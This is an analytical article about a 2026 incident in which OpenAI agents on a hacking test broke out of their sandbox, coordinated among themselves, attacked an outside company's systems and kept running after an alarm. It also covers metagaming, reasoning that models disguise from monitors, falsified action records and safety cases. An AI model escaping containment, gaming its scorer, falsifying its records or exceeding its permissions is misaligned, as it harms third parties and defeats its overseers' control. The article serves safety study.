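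Outsiders had some warning that monitoring could fail. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of its monitoring of internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind. Most outside evaluators had tested models through a remote connection and could not see the sandboxes or monitors.

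### Why the test was part of the hazard

If a test environment has any connection to real networks, testers can't use what they gave an agent at the start to work out how much harm it could do, because it can acquire passwords, computers and helpers during the test. A blast engineer who detonates a tent full of hydrogen, by contrast, knows in advance how much energy is in the tent and can stand at a safe distance.

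To find out the most a model can do, testers have to remove safeguards, let the model reason at length and ask it to break into things, all of which make an accident more likely. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. Preliminary experiments suggested that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could cut this rate more than a hundredfold. Even if that reduction is real, crudely applying a hundredfold cut to the 700 attackers would leave 7.

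The impossible tasks made matters worse. Before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

Testers can use an impossible task to find out whether a model will admit that it can't do it. But if a test of hacking ability includes an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up, an agent that keeps trying has only improper options left. OpenAI is now training its models to say when a task seems broken, and to stop.

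OpenAI found that during one of the internal model's training runs, the agents increasingly probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts worked and earned a reward, which made the model more likely to try them again. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also increased during that run. The hazard therefore existed well before the July test began.

If OpenAI had run ExploitGym with all its usual protections, it would have learned less about what an attacker could do after removing them. The same conflict between safety and learning what a model can do arose in its study of gpt-oss, where researchers trained the most dangerous version they could. A developer can reduce the conflict by physically disconnecting the test from other networks, although some tasks need outside software or data.

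### When a model recognises a test

A test is a poor proxy for real use if the model can tell the two apart. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and compares a test in which this happens to one whose questions the model saw during training. A model may behave well only because it expects a grader to be watching, or carelessly because it thinks nothing in a test is real.

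Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 95 per cent of the time, while an unsafe one that mistakes the test for real work passes 30 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 7 per cent.

Suppose an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and, when it does, behaves as well as a safe one. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 20 per cent to only 14 per cent. If an unsafe model recognises the test every time, the chance stays at 20 per cent after a pass.

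In June OpenAI reported more metagaming from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5 on a set of tests, and found it especially in tests with impossible coding tasks. A few weeks later, ExploitGym also combined metagaming with impossible tasks. The agents kept working for days after they had the flags because they had a mistaken theory about the scorer. Some of them noted in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company, so they were not simply confused about what was real.

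OpenAI's best answer to the problem is to have the new model respond to real past conversations with customers, which it rarely treats as a test. This makes the proxy more realistic but limits it to situations that have already come up in those conversations, and they do not include a thousand agents with impossible tasks and a shared message board.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model not disguising it. OpenAI tested this by telling models to reason in a particular style, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Compliance was therefore still rare, and in July the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

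### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to be required to produce safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and explains why the evidence for each is good enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and the aviation, car and other industries have used it since.

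For the ExploitGym test, the main claim might have been that the agents could not harm anyone outside OpenAI. It would have rested on three smaller claims, that the agents could not reach the internet, that they could not take over other systems, and that staff would notice and stop them if they did. OpenAI's tests of the sandbox would have supported the first claim but would not have been enough, because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. But the method also requires people to revisit the argument when something contradicts it, and all three claims had failed before the July test began. Agents reached the internet on 26 May, took over the package store on 26 June, and kept running after the alarm on 27 June.

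A written argument might not have changed anyone's mind, since OpenAI's staff already had most of this evidence. Safety engineers have worried for decades about "paper safety", in which people write a document to justify a decision they have already made.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accuse AI researchers of using the term "safety case" without most of the method. Their main objection is that safety cases in AI usually come too late, arguing that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing badly wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step. The paper was written before the break-ins, which support this objection because the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released, so a safety case for release would not have covered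 it. OpenAI's proposal to require a safety case before training continues partly answers the objection, but the critics would still want it to cover the system's whole life, including its use and retirement.

They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is supported directly by evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Claims that a sandbox is secure need the same explanation. If testers can't find a way out, the sandbox may be secure, or the agents may be better at finding one than the testers.

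Some AI researchers imply that arguments about an organisation's culture and training apply only to less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, because people have to manage a powerful system they don't fully understand. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue supports their view.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in METR's investigation of the attack, has a different objection to safety cases. He argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about whether companies under commercial pressure would write a proper one. A developer that has to prove its system safe has slightly more reason to look for supporting evidence than one that has to report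 its risks.

An outside check would help with either kind of document. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work continuously, publish at least every three months and examine monitoring, security controls and the models' behaviour. Evaluators with that access could test the claims in a safety case instead of only reading them.

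### What the incidents cannot show

The known harm was small. The agents took limited internal data and source code from Hugging Face, and a change they proposed to one of its private repositories never reached live software. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. The agents were trying to get a better score, not to destroy anything. A person with the same tools and a different aim could have done more harm, but nobody has observed how much.

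The evidence about deception is similarly limited. The agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, so the July break-ins provide little evidence of how a model would behave if it were hiding from its overseers.

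There are too few cases to estimate a useful rate. If one break-in of this size happened at OpenAI in the first seven months of 2026, a standard 95 per cent interval for the expected number in such a period runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. As with other AI incidents, the count also depends on what companies notice and disclose. OpenAI has since changed its models, sandboxes and monitoring, so even an exact rate for those months would not apply to later ones.

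Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI. It let METR and Redwood Research examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so their report is not an independent check on how staff handled the early warnings. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the internal model, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without saying so.

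The July incidents showed that agents can leave a test, organise themselves and attack a stranger's network without a human telling them to. Before then, a sceptic could have excluded that scenario from the list of credible accidents. The incidents ended when the developer found out and shut the agents down. In a worst-case credible failure, the agents would also have to resist or outlast the shutdown and do serious damage. METR had judged in the spring that agents could not yet make themselves that robust. The July incidents are consistent with that judgement but hardly test it. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model did regain administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind, but they too were working on a test.
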